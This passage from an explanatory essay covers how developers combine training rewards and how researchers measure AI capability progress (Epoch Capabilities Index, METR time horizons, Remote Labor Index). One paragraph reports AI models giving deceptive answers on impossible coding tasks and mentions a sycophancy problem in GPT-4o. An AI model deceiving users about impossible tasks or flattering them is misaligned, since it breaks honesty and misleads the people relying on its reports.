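0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search.

The rubric has the largest weight, but it may not have the most influence at every stage. If half of the early reports break the required format and the format reward is all or nothing, that reward has a spread of 0.5 and contributes 0.10. Rubric scores with a spread of 0.1 would contribute only 0.05. Once every report follows the format, the format reward contributes nothing and the rubric matters more, even though the formula hasn't changed.

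### What developers combined in 2026

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in 2026, show how several kinds of reward can coexist. DeepSeek says it first trained separate specialists for different domains, using example answers followed by GRPO, and then merged them into a single model. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains AI models, says each specialist had its own prompts and rewards. During the merger, the final model wrote its own answers and learned from the specialists' guidance on them. The developer therefore never has to combine a reward for mathematics with one for writing in the same weighted sum, but still has to decide how much the final model should learn from each specialist.

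To train V4 on tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the older kind of reward model, a separate model that outputs only a number, with one that writes out its judgements. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that this reduced the need for human labels but still required evaluation data guided by rubrics. Reinforcement learning also improved the judging. The older kind of reward model thus lost its place at DeepSeek, at least for these tasks, but learned judgements of quality remained part of the training.

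OpenAI describes its mixture of rewards in more general terms. In its second account of the GPT-4o update, it said that it rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. For GPT-5 it added the sycophancy score and a reward for admitting that a task was impossible. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive responses in 17 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks, compared with 47 per cent for its predecessor, o3. The two models differ in many ways, so the new reward may explain only part of the improvement.

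Combining rewards is also common in research on systems of cooperating agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that most of the larger or more practical systems it highlights combine several families of reward. It lists "signal drowning" as one of the risks, which is the same problem as in the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

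Preference models, verifiable rewards and rubrics took turns as the favourite research topic, but each new type of reward mostly took over tasks that the older ones handled badly. Checking against known answers still works well for mathematics, and someone still has to judge whether a story is good. The most likely reason for an older reward to disappear completely is that a newer one does the same job better, as seems to have happened to DeepSeek's older reward model.

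### How much developers disclose

This history relies heavily on DeepSeek because few leading developers publish comparable detail. It lacks most of the rewards that companies tried and quietly abandoned, and the weights given to each reward in nearly every commercial mixture. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in unusual detail because millions of people had noticed the problem.

When a model improves after its developer announces a new kind of reward, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from other changes to training, because even a detailed report can omit them. *DAPO* reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correct answers scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent with the same starting model, and *DAPO* suggests that the R1 report may have omitted important details. The check for correct answers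 stayed the same, but the model reached 50 per cent only after five changes to how the algorithm limits its updates, how it treats long answers and which prompts it uses.

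## Measures that combine many tests: whether capability gains accumulate

Outsiders can see a model's test results but rarely the rewards that shaped it. Most tests can't show whether an ability persists, because people stop running new models on them within a few years. Researchers get around this by joining many overlapping tests into one long scale. Some have also built measures that don't depend on old tests, such as the length of task a model can complete.

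### Joining tests on one scale

The method resembles one that psychologists use for exams. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each test gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope controls how quickly the score rises around that point, so a test with a steep slope goes from hard to nearly solved with a small gain in ability.

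In this invented example, an old test has a difficulty of 1, a newer one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2:

| | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1.0 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| Model Q | 2.5 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| Model R | 3.5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |

Models Q and R are 46 points apart on the new test, but Model R is only 4 points better on the old one. Someone who saw only the old test might think that progress had nearly stopped after Model Q.

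In practice researchers know only the scores and have to work backwards, using

*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

Suppose that P took only the old test, R took only the new one, and Q took both. Q's 95.3 per cent on the old test gives a logarithm of 3, so its ability is 1 + 3/2, or 2.5. Its 26.9 per cent on the new test gives a logarithm of −1. If the new test's slope is 2, its difficulty must be 3. R's 73.1 per cent then puts its ability at 3.5. P and R now have places on the same scale, although they never took the same test. (Finding the new test's slope as well would take a second model that took both.)

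The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A computer then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores.

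Newer models came out ahead even though the formula contains no release dates. Ability rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 1.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and 2.65 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The best ability available rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This trend doesn't depend on a handful of tests. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, the median rise was 0.54 units a year.

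We would expect a steady climb if gains persist, but the climb alone can't rule out mean reversion. If half of each gain disappeared every six months and developers added the same new gain *g* each time, ability would level off at 2*g* above its long-run level. But developers were also spending more and more on training. If each new gain was larger than the last, ability could have kept rising even while older gains shrank.

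Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined index mentioned earlier. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. On that scale, 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the conversion. The leaders' scores listed earlier rose at about 16 points a year from August 2025 to April 2026, so progress among public models continued at about the earlier pace or slightly faster.

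Progress may have been faster inside the companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, reports that the company's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was before. That estimate includes unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

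### Whether scores on different tests rise together

One number can summarise a model only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tests. If *n* models took both tests and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across 17 benchmarks the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The method note gives 15 benchmarks and has the last two figures the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

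Comparing models from different years inflates these correlations. Suppose three models from 2026 beat three models from 2023 on both of two tests, but within each year the tests rank the models in opposite orders. The differences in rank are 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2, so the squares add up to 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. The tests seem to agree fairly well, even though they disagree about every pair of models from the same year.

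Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. METR's measure, for example, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Some pairs of tests share only five models. With so few, the correlation between two unrelated tests would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the median is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

The inflation matters most to someone choosing between two current models, because a high correlation across years is weak evidence that the model that is better at coding is also better at mathematics. It matters less for judging whether gains accumulate. If later models beat earlier ones on tests of quite different things, that is evidence of cumulative progress, even if the tests rank models released in the same month differently.

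### One large factor and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks the correlations down further using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests.

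The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Many results were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look more consistent than they are.

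A large first component may reflect one underlying ability that, when improved, makes a model better at many unrelated tasks. It may instead reflect many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

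If the first explanation is right, a skill that nobody trains for should survive as long as the general ability keeps improving. Under the second, the skill may need continued training, and training on other things could erode it, as in the forgetting experiments described earlier. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard of open models seemed to stand in for the models' size. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a statistical method that ignores size will find a general factor even if that factor only reflects size. A statistical model that treated size separately no longer had this factor, and its estimates of ability predicted results on new tests more accurately. Gains that come from size are still real, but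 "general capability" may then partly describe how large developers have made their models.

### Time horizons and paid work

METR's time horizon doesn't come from existing benchmarks' scores. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. If a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−α(log *h* − log *t*))).

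The horizon *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. If α is 0.6 and the logarithms are to base 2, a model with a 10-hour horizon will complete at least 80 per cent of tasks only if they take people about two hours or less.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with a larger set of tasks and got the same doubling time, 196 days, although it kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The original tasks had become too short for the best models, and most took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

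In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that models' horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with a best of about an hour in March 2025. That increase over 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, though this is only a rough check because the tasks changed.

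The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 16 points a year, horizons would double every 3.8 months. Ho and colleagues did not include METR's tasks in their 38 benchmarks, so the rates don't agree simply because the same scores were counted twice.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work because it uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since agents failed almost every project in 2025, such a large rise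 is unlikely to be luck.

### Doubts about speed

None of these measures has a natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that they can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not "50 per cent better".

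The Remote Labor Index shows how much the choice of unit matters. Here are two steps on it, measured in three ways:

| | From 2.5% to 21% | From 21% to 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Ratio of scores | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Change in log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)) | 2.34 | 0.97 |

The second step was slightly larger in percentage points but much smaller on the other two measures. The agents improved on all three measures.

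Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the size of each step depends on the assumed logistic curve, which could be wrong. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. They also found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 1.0) was larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 0.6), though many people had been less impressed by it. Their data on early models were sparse, but Lewis sees no reason why the intervals should match anyone's impressions.

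Time horizons do have a natural unit, but hours aren't units of ability. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined. Measured in doublings, the increase was 1.3. The estimates are also very uncertain for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

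The same doubts apply to claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain in ability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024. But in simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found a similar change in several measures around the time reasoning models appeared.

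Lewis suspects that the tests are partly responsible. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their fitted slopes were also about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. The type of task also changes within METR's set. The shortest quarter are simple actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that require many such actions in a row. As in the earlier 20-step example, a small improvement on each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. Progress will therefore look faster once models reach the longer jobs, even if they are improving at the same rate.

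This would make the two measures' agreement about an acceleration less convincing, since both switched to a different kind of task at around the same level of ability. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would look similar. The dispute is about how fast models improved.

### Doubts about breadth

Other objections concern what the scores mean outside the tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that researchers historically designed benchmarks to show how useful a system was for some application, not to measure general cognitive ability. Combining many such tests doesn't automatically measure something broader. Kearns makes a related point about the names of benchmarks. A model that scores well on a "mathematical reasoning" benchmark may still do poorly when someone rewords the problems or changes the names in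 them.

The index also can't cover an ability that nobody has built a test for. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them. If so, people have little reason to build new tests for things that models already do well. If models later got worse at those things, a combined index might miss the change.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the times were a small, biased sample. METR itself had already listed several differences from real work: a program can score every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes. Timing slower or faster people would change the hours attached to each task. But if they were slower by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would rise by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

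*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, compares such forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It argues that models complete much shorter tasks in real research work than the charts imply. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that models complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew from June to October, but far more slowly than forecasters had projected.

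Part of the gap may come from training with verifiable rewards, which favours skills that a program can check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability progress does.

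Performance on open-ended work can improve even while the gap grows. The rise on the Remote Labor Index, where success depends on a judgement of quality, suggests that it is improving, and in November METR also reported progress on tasks that are hard to score. But the best agent still fell short of the professional's standard on nearly three-fifths of the index's freelance projects, while models were solving famous problems in mathematics.

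### Whether the old abilities are still there

If scores rose only on the tests that developers care about, it would be unclear whether overall capability was rising. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported results with ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Dividing the benchmarks at random often produced a gap that large.

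With so few tests, modest tuning could go unnoticed, and a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting it. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. But if most of the progress since 2023 had been specific to the reported tests, the gap should have been much larger.

Losses are harder to rule out on tests that people have stopped using. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4's ability implies a score of about 83 per cent on WinoGrande, and GPT-5's implies about 93. The curve gives the GPT-5 figure whether or not anyone has given GPT-5 the test. If a new model had lost an old skill, the index would not show the loss until someone tested that skill. Even then, one bad result among many might barely change the model's score.

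The simplest way to check whether capability gains last is to run current models on abandoned benchmarks, but few such results have been published. Few models released since mid-2024 have scores on older question-and-answer tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA. The closest example is the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, on which several current models solved nearly every task. This is encouraging, but only a few months had passed since the original version fell out of favour.

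METR's results provide a second partial check, because METR gives each model the whole set of tasks, including short ones that earlier models could already do. Lewis found that the share of tasks completed rose almost linearly until about 2024 and faster after that. If models had been losing short tasks as fast as they gained long ones, the total would have stayed flat. The total could still hide small losses, and Opus 4.6 did fail some of the short tasks.

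A better test would run both current models and the former leaders on benchmarks that have been out of use for years, with the original prompts and scoring. Higher scores for the current models would be only weak evidence of progress, since the answers have had years to leak into training data. Lower scores would be more informative because leaks should push scores up, but researchers would still have to check whether the current models had lost the skill or were just answering in a format that the old grader couldn't parse.
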